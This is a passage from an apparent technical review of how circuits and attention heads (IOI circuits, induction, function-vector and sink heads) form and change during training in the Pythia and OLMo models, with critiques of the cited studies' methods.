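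Later work raises doubts about some of the labels. For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that experiments on the heads of published circuits and describes what each head does. For Pythia-160M they used the circuit from Tigges and colleagues, which has 14 heads in seven groups. The agent did not consistently find the expected attention pattern in L2H6, which Tigges and colleagues had labelled a previous-token head. Haklay and colleagues then checked the head on 150 examples from the Pile. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases, so the label describes what the head does on only some inputs.

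Haklay and colleagues also tested the groups without relying on labels. They swapped the weights of two heads, first those that set attention and then those that set the output, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Swapping two heads that do the same job should change little. They summarized the results with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the members of a group resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders. The published groups for Pythia-160M scored 0.10, compared with an average of −0.24 for random groups and 0.21 for the published groups in GPT-2 small. The groups in Pythia-160M are therefore better than random ones but less distinct than those in GPT-2 small.

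### Heads that gain and lose a function

The heads that fill these roles change during training. In Pythia-160M, L4H6 begins to act as a name-mover head after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stops at about 30 billion, near step 14,000. The model's main successor head, L5H9, loses its successor behaviour towards the end of training, as L11H0 becomes a stronger successor head.

Performance stays steady through these changes. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair may help, meaning that other components compensate when one stops contributing, but they did not test this. The copy score for name-mover heads ignores where a head attends, so the fall in L4H6's score shows only that the head has stopped copying names, not how much the model relied on it.

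Earlier studies of smaller models had found that attention heads and abilities stayed constant once they formed, but Tigges and colleagues note that those studies covered at most 50 million tokens of training. The attention head L4H6 kept its function for about 26 billion tokens, hundreds of times longer.

### Testing whether the algorithm changes

A circuit's heads can change while its method stays the same. To test whether the method also changes, Tigges and colleagues applied the path-patching ratio introduced earlier to each step of the IOI algorithm. The ratio's numerator is the effect of the heads of the expected type.

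| Step | Heads in the numerator | Test for counting a head | Where the effect goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the name | Name-mover and copy-suppression heads | Copy score or copy-suppression score above 10% | Directly to the logits |
| Steering attention | S-inhibition heads | Removing the head's signal lowers the logit difference and moves the name-movers' attention from "Mary" to "John" | Through the name-mover heads |
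| Detecting the repetition | Induction and duplicate-token heads | Above-average score, plus a manual check of the attention pattern | Through the S-inhibition heads |

Suppose the known name-mover and copy-suppression heads have a combined effect of 3 on the logit difference, and all the heads together have an effect of 4. The ratio for choosing the name is then 75%. If one name-mover head stops working and another takes over with the same effect, the ratio stays at 75%. If a head of some unknown type takes over 1.5 of the known heads' effect, the ratio falls to 37.5%.

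Tigges and colleagues calculated the ratios for models from 160M to 2.8B, using every checkpoint of Pythia-160M after the circuit had formed and about a third of the checkpoints of the larger models. The ratio for choosing the name stays above 70%, and the others are generally above 50%. None of the ratios shifts dramatically in any model, even when individual heads change function. L4H6 stopped copying names during the period they tested, and no unknown type of head took over a large part of the task.

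However, the ratios would not detect every change of method. The first ratio combines name-mover heads with copy-suppression heads, so it could stay the same even if Pythia-160M came to rely less on promoting "Mary" and more on demoting "John". Reporting the two types separately would reveal such a change. The ratio for detecting the repetition similarly combines induction heads with duplicate-token heads, which recognize a repeated name in different ways.

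The rules for counting heads are also loose in places. An above-average induction score is easy to reach, because most heads in a model are not induction heads and the average is therefore small. A ratio just above 50% means that unclassified heads account for almost half of the effect at that step. Tigges and colleagues also add up absolute effects, and their appendix includes negative name-mover heads, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. But the main text counts a head only if removing it lowers the logit difference. Under the appendix's rule, a head that works against the right answer can raise the share of the effect that the algorithm seems to explain.

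The largest gap is at the start of training. The ratios begin only when every type of head is present in the circuit, so they would miss an earlier method that lacked one of these types. There is reason to expect one, because *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that accuracy on IOI falls well below chance within the first 3000 steps and then recovers. The evidence for a stable algorithm applies to the long period after the circuit forms, and provides little information about how the model learned the algorithm.

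Tigges and colleagues warn against extending the result to harder tasks. IOI has few plausible solutions, so a model that has found one may have little to gain from switching to another. A task that allows many methods could show a different pattern.

### Circuits compared as sets of components

The path-patching ratios cover only IOI. To compare circuits on all four tasks, Tigges and colleagues measured the overlap in heads and MLPs between two circuits using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no shared components.

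The researchers smoothed this measure over training, and printed the formula as

$$\hat{x}_t = 0.5\,x_{t-1} + 0.5\,x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the similarity at checkpoint $t$. As printed, the formula averages two neighbouring values and ignores all the earlier ones, whereas the text describes a weighting over all previous checkpoints. The usual formula for such a weighting has the previous average, $\hat{x}_{t-1}$, where the printed one has $x_{t-1}$, so a missing hat is the likely explanation. The difference is smaller than it looks. With the usual formula the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the five most recent values account for 97% of the result.

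Either version mostly reflects recent checkpoints, and the description leaves unclear which earlier circuit each $x_t$ refers to. If it is the one just before, the measure can stay high while the whole circuit gradually changes. For example, if a circuit of 100 components loses five of its original components and gains five new ones at every checkpoint, each circuit has a similarity of 0.90 to the one before it, but none of the original components remain after 20 checkpoints.

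By this measure, larger models have more stable circuits. Similarity is lower and fluctuates more in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, and the gendered-pronoun circuit can change considerably even late in training. Tigges and colleagues also compared each circuit with the final one, which does reveal gradual change. This similarity rises over training but fluctuates often as components enter and leave the circuit. It rises more smoothly when connections are weighted by their importance, so much of the fluctuation probably comes from components with little influence.

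Larger models also tend to have larger circuits. The correlation between a model's size and its average number of circuit components is 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for both IOI and subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. Tigges and colleagues interpret this to mean that larger models have more heads doing the same job, rather than more specialized heads.

With only six models, these correlations are weak evidence. A correlation based on six points has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only the one for the greater-than task does. The number of components a circuit could include also doesn't always increase with model size, since Pythia-1B has far fewer heads than Pythia-410M. Within a single model, circuit size sometimes stays steady during training and sometimes fluctuates widely, and the researchers found no pattern by model or task.

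### How much of the change comes from the search

Two circuits can differ because the model changed or because the search found different components that do the same job. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by keeping each model's weights fixed and varying only the prompts.

The main task is to copy a token from earlier in a sequence. Each prompt contains five random tokens, a target token, ten other tokens, and then the first five again. The correct next token is the target. The researchers sorted tokens into four bands by how often they occur in the Pile and drew the prompts for each circuit from one band or from a mixture that follows the tokens' natural frequencies. They made three independent prompt sets for each of these five conditions, which gave 75 circuits across five Pythia models from 70M to 1.4B.

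They extracted these circuits with ACDC, a slower method than EAP-IG. ACDC removes a connection if corrupting it changes the model's predictions by less than a threshold, then continues with the remaining connections. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity of the connections in two circuits from the same model, and then the accuracy of each method's circuits when they have the same number of connections.

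| Model | Similarity, same band | Similarity, different bands | Accuracy, ACDC | Accuracy, EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 24% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 15% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 9% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 6% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 2% |

Circuits extracted from the same weights, for the same task and with tokens of the same frequency, still differ considerably. In Pythia-1.4B, two such circuits share on average less than 40% of their combined connections. Changing the frequency band lowers the similarity only slightly further.

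These differences had almost no effect on what the circuits do. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on another set of prompts from the same band, it was 99.0% to 101.7% as accurate as on its own set. They also took connections that appeared in only one band's circuits and added them to a core common to all five conditions. These connections helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as the band they came from. In the models from 160M upward, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy.

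The tests could have detected a real difference. The researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for each rule. In those six, the same procedure found circuits that differed in both connections and function.

A change in a circuit between two Pythia checkpoints is therefore weak evidence that the model now works differently. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint removes one source of variation, but a small change in the weights can still affect which of two nearly equivalent connections is included in the circuit. To measure this effect, researchers would need to extract the circuit several times at a single checkpoint as a baseline. They could also run the circuit from one checkpoint with the weights of the next. If it still worked, the components that had been added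 or dropped would probably not matter much.

The results also complicate the finding by Tigges and colleagues that larger models have more stable circuits, because repeated extraction became less consistent with size, falling from 0.795 in Pythia-70M to 0.385 in Pythia-1.4B. Both trends can be true, since Tigges and colleagues compared components across checkpoints, whereas these figures compare connections at a fixed set of weights. A larger model may use a steady set of heads and MLPs but have many interchangeable connections between them, so repeated searches could return different ones.

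Bayat Makou and colleagues criticize Tigges and colleagues for comparing circuits by their heads without testing whether the differences affect what the circuits do. Keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component can make a circuit look much better than it is. It raised the accuracy of the common core by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and by 85 in Pythia-1.4B. Tigges and colleagues' 80% test avoids this inflation because it corrupts each connection outside the circuit. The criticism applies more strongly to their comparisons of which components belong to each circuit.

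The low accuracy of EAP-IG in the table is a smaller problem for Tigges and colleagues because they let a circuit grow until it passes the 80% test, instead of fixing its size in advance. Their scores also compare a few candidate answers, while the copying task requires the exact token to rank first in the whole vocabulary. EAP-IG probably gives them larger circuits with more connections that the model doesn't need, and these connections are the most likely to appear and disappear between checkpoints.

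None of this undermines the evidence for the changes in L4H6 and L5H9. The copy and successor scores depend on what a head's own weights do to a token, so noise in the search is unlikely to explain the changes. The results of Bayat Makou and colleagues mildly support the claim that the algorithm is stable, since they show how the same computation can produce circuits that look different.

According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Franco and colleagues (2026) found that different templates for the IOI sentence, such as those with the names in a different order, led to systematically different circuits in Pythia-160M and two other models. The same name-mover head could use different internal signals for different templates while still copying the right name. A circuit extracted from a mixture of templates averages over these variants. If the balance among them shifted during training, the extracted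 circuit could gain or lose components even though each variant worked as before.

### A closer look at subject-verb agreement

Tigges and colleagues did not apply the path-patching ratios to subject-verb agreement, which they describe as a task that MLPs perform with little involvement from attention heads. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed this task through training in Pythia-1B and in ten versions of Pythia-410M with different random seeds. They examined individual neurons, the units within an MLP that each detect a pattern.

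They used pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", and counted a pair as correct only if the model preferred the right verb in both. Up to step 512, every model got less than 2% of the pairs right, because all of them preferred the singular verb whatever the subject. Pythia-1B got 99.0% right at step 2000 and 94.8% at the end of training.

To find the neurons responsible, Yao and colleagues ranked those active at the subject by their estimated support for the correct verb, then looked for the smallest top-ranked group that passed two tests. Replacing the group's activity with its average had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the correct verb, and replacing it with the activity from the other sentence in the pair had to move the preference at least halfway towards the other verb.

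These groups generally shrank as training went on, even though performance had already levelled off. But in Pythia-1B, the group shrank from about 42 neurons at step 8000 to 21 at step 18,000, then grew to 41 at step 50,000. Yao and colleagues interpolated these sizes between powers of two, so small differences mean little, but this rebound is too large to dismiss as interpolation error. The group's membership was more stable than its size. All 21 neurons from step 18,000 were in the earlier group of 42, and 18 of them were still in the group at the end of training.

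The attention heads changed more. Information about the subject can reach the end of the prompt only through attention, and early in training L15H7 and L15H2 carried nearly all of it. By step 18,000, L13H7 had become the most important head, and it stayed so. In the finished model, averaging out L13H7 alone removes 67% of the preference for the right verb. The agreement circuit may consist mostly of MLP neurons, but a description that leaves out the heads would miss the largest change after the ability forms.

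The outline of the computation stays the same throughout. Neurons at the subject encode whether it is singular or plural, a few heads carry that information to the end of the prompt, and later neurons determine the verb form. At this level of detail, the algorithm for agreement is as stable as the one for IOI. At the level of specific heads and neuron counts, the circuit at step 2000 differs from the one at step 143,000.

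## The order in which attention heads appear

Researchers can score individual heads at any checkpoint, including those too early for circuit extraction, and compare when different kinds of head form. In the Pythia models, induction heads have formed by around step 1,000. Function-vector heads appear at around step 16,000, and attention sinks keep spreading until the end of training.

### The bump in the loss

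This line of work began with Olsson and colleagues, who followed 34 transformers through training. Their small models had one to six layers, some without MLPs. They saved 200 snapshots of each small model over about 10 billion tokens. Their full-scale models had four to 40 layers and up to 13 billion parameters, but they saved only 14 or 15 snapshots of each.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines in-context learning as a model predicting tokens better when it has more preceding text, and measures it as the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and then stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability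 at position 500 as at position 50. The final value was nearly the same for a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters.

In the same window, the prefix-matching scores of some heads rose abruptly and the loss curve showed a bump, a short stretch of unusually fast improvement. The models' predictions also changed as one would expect from heads that copy. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", which had occurred before, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had always followed "Mrs" until then. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed neither the bump nor the abrupt rise in prefix-matching scores.

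Olsson and colleagues report that no scheduled change in the training settings explains when induction heads form. This is less certain for the small models, because their learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens. Their induction heads formed at roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens.

### Which evidence was causal

The hypothesis that Olsson and colleagues wanted to support was that induction heads produce most of a model's in-context learning. They rated their own evidence by type of model, and only three of their six arguments draw on measurements or experiments across training:

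| Evidence that induction heads do most of the work | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Full-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and ability appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture moves both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing the heads removes the ability | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | No experiment |

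The architectural experiment made induction heads easier to form. Olsson and colleagues let each head $h$ blend the key at position $j$, which is the vector that the head compares with the current position, with the key one place before it:

$$k_j^h \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \left(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\right)k_{j-1}^h$$

The model learns the number $\alpha^h$ in training, and the function $\sigma$ turns it into a proportion between 0 and 1. With this change, a head can attend to a position whose preceding token matches the current one, without a previous-token head to label the positions first. One-layer models with blended keys acquired the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack, and two-layer models with blended keys acquired it earlier than usual.

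Removing heads gave stronger evidence. In the small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all in-context learning, from the start of the window to the end of training. Olsson and colleagues consider the same experiment only suggestive for small models with MLPs, because some of the ability could come from heads and MLPs working together. They did not run it on the full-scale models. The compute required grows faster than model size, since larger models have more heads to remove and each run takes more compute.

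The other three arguments make the hypothesis plausible but are not tests of it in large models. For example, one head in the 40-layer model copies repeated random tokens, so it is an induction head by the usual test. It also attends to the matching word when the same text appears in English, French and German.

For large models, the evidence is mostly that the timing matches, and the timing is known only roughly. Olsson and colleagues saved these models each time the number of steps had doubled. For most sizes, this gives snapshots at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls inside the window. They also suggest a possible common cause, which is that the models may be learning at this point to combine heads in different layers. This would produce induction heads along with other mechanisms that nobody has identified.

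### How to score a function-vector head

"In-context learning" has a second, more common meaning, picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt (also called few-shot learning). In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads as explanations for few-shot learning in 12 models. They also scored the heads at eight checkpoints in the seven Pythia models, which ranged from 70M to 6.9B.

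Their induction score is the prefix-matching score introduced earlier, while the function-vector score comes from a patching experiment. For the task of giving opposites, it works like this:

1. Run the model on 100 prompts, each with ten correct pairs, such as *hot, cold* and *big, small*, followed by a new word. Average the head's output over the prompts.
2. Shuffle the answers so that the pairs read *hot, small* and *big, cold*. The prompt contains the same words but no longer demonstrates the task.
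3. Run the model on the shuffled prompts twice, once unchanged and once with the head's output replaced by the average from step 1. Measure how much the replacement helps the model to predict the right answer.

In symbols, the score of head $a$ on a shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$ is

$$S_{FV}(a \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

where $\bar{a}^{\,t}$ is the head's average output on task $t$ and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for the right answer $y$. Yin and Steinhardt average this over 37 tasks. Because the average in step 1 covers many different words, it can't contain the answer to any one prompt. A head with a high score must be supplying something about the task itself.

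### When function-vector heads form

Yin and Steinhardt find that in the seven Pythia models, induction heads emerge around step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens) and function-vector heads around step 16,000 (34 billion tokens). Induction scores rise sharply and then level off or decline a little. Function-vector scores climb slowly from step 16,000 to the end of training.

Yin and Steinhardt's early date for induction agrees with Xu's measurement at step 1000 and with the dates from Tigges and colleagues. Yin and Steinhardt used the Pythia models trained on the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed, so the agreement holds across two versions of the training text.

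These dates describe averages over the top 2% of heads for each score. That is about 20 heads in the 2.8B and 6.9B models, two or three in the 160M and 1B models, and only one in Pythia-70M, so the curves for small models reflect very few heads. A formation date for function-vector heads in Pythia-70M means little, because its function-vector scores are very low and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that it may be too small for such heads to emerge.

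Eight checkpoints leave wide gaps in a run of 143,000 steps. If the checkpoint before step 16,000 was step 4000, for instance, function-vector scores could have begun to rise anywhere between 8 and 34 billion tokens into training. The checkpoints show that induction scores rise first, since function-vector scores are still low when induction scores are already high, but they are too far apart to show that function-vector heads take 16 times as long to emerge, or that they emerge at the same step in every model.

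The two scores also measure different things, which probably makes function-vector heads seem to form later than they do. The induction score depends only on a head's attention pattern, while the function-vector score depends on the head's effect on the final answer. If an early checkpoint hasn't yet learned that "cold" is the opposite of "hot", a head that already represents "give the opposite" will score close to zero, because the rest of the model can't use that representation to produce the answer. The late appearance of these heads could therefore partly reflect when the model learned the vocabulary and facts that the 37 tasks require. Testing at earlier checkpoints whether a head's output differs between tasks would help show whether the heads themselves form late.

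### How few-shot accuracy moves with each

Few-shot accuracy begins to improve at about the time induction heads appear, then keeps improving gradually until the end of training. This long rise looks more like that of the function-vector heads than that of the induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads contribute to the first improvement and function-vector heads to the later ones.

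They tested how much each type matters by removing heads from fully trained models and measuring accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Some heads score high as both induction heads and function-vector heads, so when removing one type, they kept the top 2% of the other. With this precaution, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy substantially, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size.

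The result was reversed on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with at least 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed in larger models. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two papers therefore comes from their different definitions of in-context learning. A model can need induction heads to use a long text well and function-vector heads to follow a pattern of examples.

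These removals show that induction heads explain little of the few-shot learning in the larger finished models, even though induction heads and few-shot accuracy start to rise at the same time. Induction heads might have explained more at step 4000, when the function-vector heads were weak or absent. Removing each type of head at intermediate checkpoints would test this directly. Accuracy can also rise without any contribution from either type of head, simply because the model has learned more words and facts.

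### Attention sinks spread through Pythia-1B

Xu's study of Pythia-1B also tracked attention sinks. At each checkpoint, Xu gave every head a selectivity score for how strongly it attended to each of six kinds of position, including the first token, the previous token and the position an induction head would choose. A head counts as a sink if its score for the first token is the highest of the six and at least 30.

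That threshold is lenient. In a sequence of 256 tokens, it corresponds to about a tenth of the head's attention, so some heads in the count may fall well short of putting most of their attention on the first token. The totals below combine Xu's published shares with the counts for individual layers:

| Step | Tokens | Sink heads out of 128 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.07 billion | 0 | 0% |
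| 3000 | 6.29 billion | 14 | 10.9% |
| 10,000 | 21.0 billion | 38 | 29.7% |
| 38,000 | 79.7 billion | 59 | 46.1% |
| 143,000 | 299.9 billion | 74 | 57.8% |

Xu reports that sinks reach 30% of heads at about 80 billion tokens. The model was already within one head of that share at 21 billion tokens, so Xu's figure is nearly four times what the growth of the sinks would suggest. The timing of the first 14 sinks is also uncertain. They formed somewhere between steps 512 and 3000, as did the first strong induction head.

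The first sinks appear in layers 6 to 14 of the model's 16 layers, which are numbered from 0. Layer 4 has none at step 3000, but seven of its eight heads are sinks by step 10,000, and all eight are by the end of training. Layers 0 to 3 never have any.

Those eight heads in layer 4 include L4H4, the strongest induction head in the finished model. A head can therefore count as a sink and still perform another function, so a sink share of 57.8% doesn't mean that more than half the heads in Pythia-1B have stopped performing other functions.

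In all three models that Xu studied, layers 0 and 1 have no sinks at any checkpoint. Xu notes that Xiao and colleagues had described a similar pattern in Meta's Llama-2-7B, and calls it a property of the architecture rather than something the models learn. The evidence does not support a claim this strong, because nothing in a transformer prevents a head in layer 0 from attending to the first token. The earliest Pythia checkpoints don't show that these layers are special either, because no layer has sinks at that stage. Xu suggests that a sink is useful only after earlier layers have mixed information from several tokens, but did not test this.

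### A jump in OLMo and a ramp in OLMoE

The other two models come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). OLMo-1B is a dense model like Pythia, which means that every token passes through all of its weights. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains 64 alternative MLPs, called experts, and sends each token through eight of them, so it uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters at a time. Both have 256 attention heads. Xu found that their shares of sink heads grew in different ways:

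| Tokens | OLMo-1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| 20–23 billion | 0% | 3.5% |
| 52 billion | 0% | not measured |
| 104–117 billion | 7.4% | 42.2% |
| 264 billion | 70.3% | not measured |
| 419 billion | not measured | 50.8% |
| 838 billion | not measured | 69.9% |
| 1,350–1,677 billion | 80.9% | 71.5% |
| Final checkpoint | 80.9% | 75.8% |

Xu interprets the rise from 7.4% to 70.3% in OLMo-1B as a sharp transition, and the growth in OLMoE and Pythia-1B as gradual. Xu believed that Ai2 had trained both OLMo-1B and OLMoE on DCLM, a corpus of filtered web text, so the difference between them seemed to come from their architectures, since OLMo-1B is a dense model and OLMoE is a mixture of experts.

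The two models were trained on different data. Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024) lists version 1.7 of Dolma, Ai2's own corpus. Ai2's *OLMoE 1B 7B 0924* (2024) lists OLMoE-mix-0924, which Ai2 described at the model's release as building heavily on the DCLM baseline data. Interconnects' *OLMoE and the hidden simplicity in training better foundation models*, a post by one of the model's makers, also says the mixture is largely DCLM.

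So the two models differ in both corpus and architecture, and we can't tell from Xu's results which difference changed the shape of the curve. Xu's other comparison, between Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B, was meant to isolate the effect of the corpus (the Pile versus Dolma), but those models also differ in their number of heads and layer arrangement. The three curves are still useful as descriptions of individual training runs.

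The contrast between jump and ramp also depends on how one measures speed. OLMo-1B's share rose by 63 percentage points over 147 billion tokens, or about 0.4 points per billion. Between steps 3000 and 10,000, Pythia-1B's share rose by 19 points over 15 billion tokens, or about 1.3 points per billion. OLMo-1B changed faster only relative to how long it had already been training, since its token count little more than doubled during the 63-point rise, while Pythia-1B's more than tripled during the 19-point rise.

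Xu describes the checkpoints before and after OLMo-1B's jump in sinks, at steps 56,000 and 126,000, as adjacent published checkpoints. But according to Ai2's model card, there is a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which would leave 69 between these two. Scoring even a few of them would show whether most of the model's sinks formed within a few billion tokens or steadily over all 147 billion.

The claim that sinks start in the middle of the network also fits OLMo-1B less well than Pythia-1B. At 117 billion tokens, all 19 of OLMo-1B's sinks are in layers 3, 4 and 5, near the bottom of its 16 layers. Xu dates the first sink, in layer 4, to 10 billion tokens. This conflicts with the sink shares of zero at 23 and 52 billion tokens, because Xu also reports that no head ever stopped being a sink.

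### Why order does not show dependence

In OLMo-1B, three induction heads are present at 23 billion tokens, before there are any lasting sinks. Xu concludes from this and from OLMoE that induction heads and sinks form in separate transitions, and that sinks take 10 to 20 times as many tokens to form. The gap is this large mainly because the thresholds differ. Induction counts as formed with three heads, but sinks count only when they make up half the model's heads. OLMoE already has nine sinks and at least five induction heads at its first published checkpoint, so only OLMo-1B gives clear evidence of which came first.

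A similar mismatch could even make a known dependence appear reversed. An induction head normally needs a previous-token head, but in OLMo-1B, Xu's milestone for previous-token heads comes at 117 billion tokens, long after the induction milestone. The previous-token milestone requires 30 such heads, whereas an induction head can work with one. In Pythia-1B, both milestones fall at step 3000, so Xu's main checkpoints can't test the mechanism's clearest prediction about order.

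The order in which attention heads form is weak evidence that one kind depends on another, even when the order is measured well. Induction heads would form before function-vector heads if function-vector heads needed them, but also if the two were unrelated and induction was easier to learn. Text is full of repeated phrases, and copying the word that followed a phrase earlier is a simpler computation than working out a task from examples. A difference in difficulty would produce the same order in every model, so finding that order in seven Pythia sizes does little to support dependence, especially as all seven were trained on the same text in the same sequence.

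Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction heads are a stepping stone to function-vector heads, partly because many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training. This is stronger evidence than the order in which the two kinds of head appear on average. But some function-vector heads have low induction scores throughout training, so a head can become a function-vector head without first being an induction head, though it could still depend on induction heads elsewhere in the model.

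Removing induction heads from a finished model can't show whether function-vector heads depend on them to form, because a component may be necessary while another is forming and unnecessary afterwards. Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training instead and observing whether function-vector heads still develop. Such an intervention can be informative. When Olsson and colleagues used blended keys to change when induction could form, the improvement in in-context learning moved with it. The experiment on function-vector heads would need a control run that suppresses an equal number of other heads, because any damage during training might slow later learning. Only a delay beyond the one in the control run would suggest that function-vector heads depend on induction.

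## Heads that change role after a circuit has formed

In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, in-context learning scores hardly changed once induction heads had formed. They warned that a lot could still be changing inside the models while the score stayed constant, so they considered their case for induction heads stronger for when the ability appears than for the end of training. The heads that do the copying early in training may not be the ones that do it at the end, just as L4H6 stopped copying names partway through Pythia-160M's training.

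### How much the first and final circuits share

Xu looked for heads that change role by screening every head for induction at each sampled checkpoint of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and OLMoE, using the selectivity threshold of 50. The first circuit consists of the heads that pass at the earliest checkpoint where any head does. Its Jaccard similarity to the final circuit is 0.33 in both Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B, and 0.29 in OLMoE.

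In Xu's figures for Pythia-1B, the circuit has five heads at 6 billion tokens and three at the end of training (L4H4, L7H0 and L7H1). L4H4 and L7H1 are in both circuits, so the overlap is two out of six distinct heads, or 0.33. The other three original heads dropped out, while L7H0 joined later and reached a selectivity of 113.

A similarity of 0.33 is higher than it may sound. A circuit of five heads and a circuit of three can have a similarity of at most 3/5, or 0.6, even if the larger contains the smaller. Two random sets of these sizes, drawn from Pythia-1B's 128 heads, would usually share no heads.

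The same score means something different in OLMo-1B, where Xu reports that heads joined the circuit but none left. A three-head circuit that lost no heads scores 0.33 only if it began with one head, and 0.33 is the highest possible score when comparing a one-head circuit with a three-head circuit. OLMo-1B's circuit grew, but the score is no evidence that any head was replaced.

Xu's other figures for OLMo-1B don't quite fit this description. Three heads pass the threshold at 23 billion tokens. Three also pass at the end of training, but one of these doesn't pass until then. If both figures are right, at least one head passed early and later fell below the threshold.

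The changes in OLMoE are much clearer. Its two strongest induction heads at 20 billion tokens, L7H15 and L6H1, had selectivities of 165 and 156, which fell to 3 and 1 by the end of training. L9H8 rose from 25 to 165. In Pythia-1B, the strongest head to drop out, L5H7, fell only to about the threshold, so a slightly different threshold could put it back in the circuit. Across thresholds from 30 to 100, Xu's similarity scores range from 0.2 to 0.5.

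These circuits are also only the earliest that Xu sampled. Pythia-1B, for instance, already had a strong induction head at step 1000. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) cites earlier work in which induction heads emerged between 64 million and 3 billion tokens. OLMoE's earliest public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, so other heads may have formed and disappeared before it.

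Circuits can also stay the same for a while. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu followed a 124-million-parameter model that trained on one collection of web text and then on another. Exactly the same five heads passed the induction threshold before and after the second phase. But that phase covered only about half a billion tokens, a quarter of the text between two neighbouring late Pythia checkpoints.

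### Why an early search still finds most of the final heads

Xu also reports that two thirds of the final induction heads already pass the screen within the first 0.3% to 2% of training. This figure measures recall, so heads that pass early and later drop out don't affect it, but they do lower Jaccard similarity.

The table compares the first circuit with the final one. Xu doesn't list all the head counts, but they follow from the similarity scores, the sizes of the final circuits and the description of which heads joined or left.

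| Model | First circuit | Final circuit | In both | Final heads found early | Early heads that last | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 67% | 40% | 0.33 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| OLMoE | 5 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 40% | 0.29 |

A researcher who screens Pythia-1B at 6 billion tokens, 2% of the way through training, finds two of the three heads that have the role at the end of training, along with three others that lose it before then.

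In the other two models, the recall figure comes from a later checkpoint than the first circuit. OLMo-1B has two of its three final heads at 10 billion tokens, or 0.3% of training. For OLMoE, Xu places the milestone at 41 billion tokens, or 0.8% of training, and describes it as two of four heads, which would be a recall of only half. Judging by the similarity score, two heads were already present at 20 billion tokens, so the milestone probably marks the third.

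The remaining heads can take far longer. In OLMoE, the last of them passes only at 1,677 billion tokens.

### Testing whether the lost heads still matter

A head can lose the induction attention pattern and still help the model copy. To test for this, Xu removed the heads that had dropped out, first at the checkpoint where they passed the screen and then in the finished model. The table shows the resulting change in accuracy on the synthetic test sequences, in percentage points.

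| Heads removed | When the first circuit was present | In the finished model | z in the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, three that became sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| Pythia-1B, final circuit | not reported | −3.8 | −2.9 |
| OLMoE, three that dropped out | −10.3 | −4.0 | below 0 |
| OLMoE, L6H1 alone (became a duplicate-token head) | not reported | −3.1 | −5.5 |
| OLMoE, L10H2 alone (became a sink) | not reported | −0.3 | −1.1 |
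| OLMoE, heads that joined later | −1.7 | −4.3 | below 0 |

The z value compares each change with the results of four to eight random draws, in which Xu removed random heads from the same layers. A value of −5.5 means accuracy fell 5.5 standard deviations further than the average across those draws. A value near zero means removing the heads had about the same effect as removing random ones.

The three Pythia heads were important at 6 billion tokens, so the screen correctly included them, even though they were not part of the final circuit. By the end of training, removing them did no harm. All three had become attention sinks, with selectivities for the first token between 83 and 184.

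Their outcome was not unusual for Pythia-1B. In that model, 58% of heads end training as sinks, so three heads picked at random would all be sinks about one time in five.

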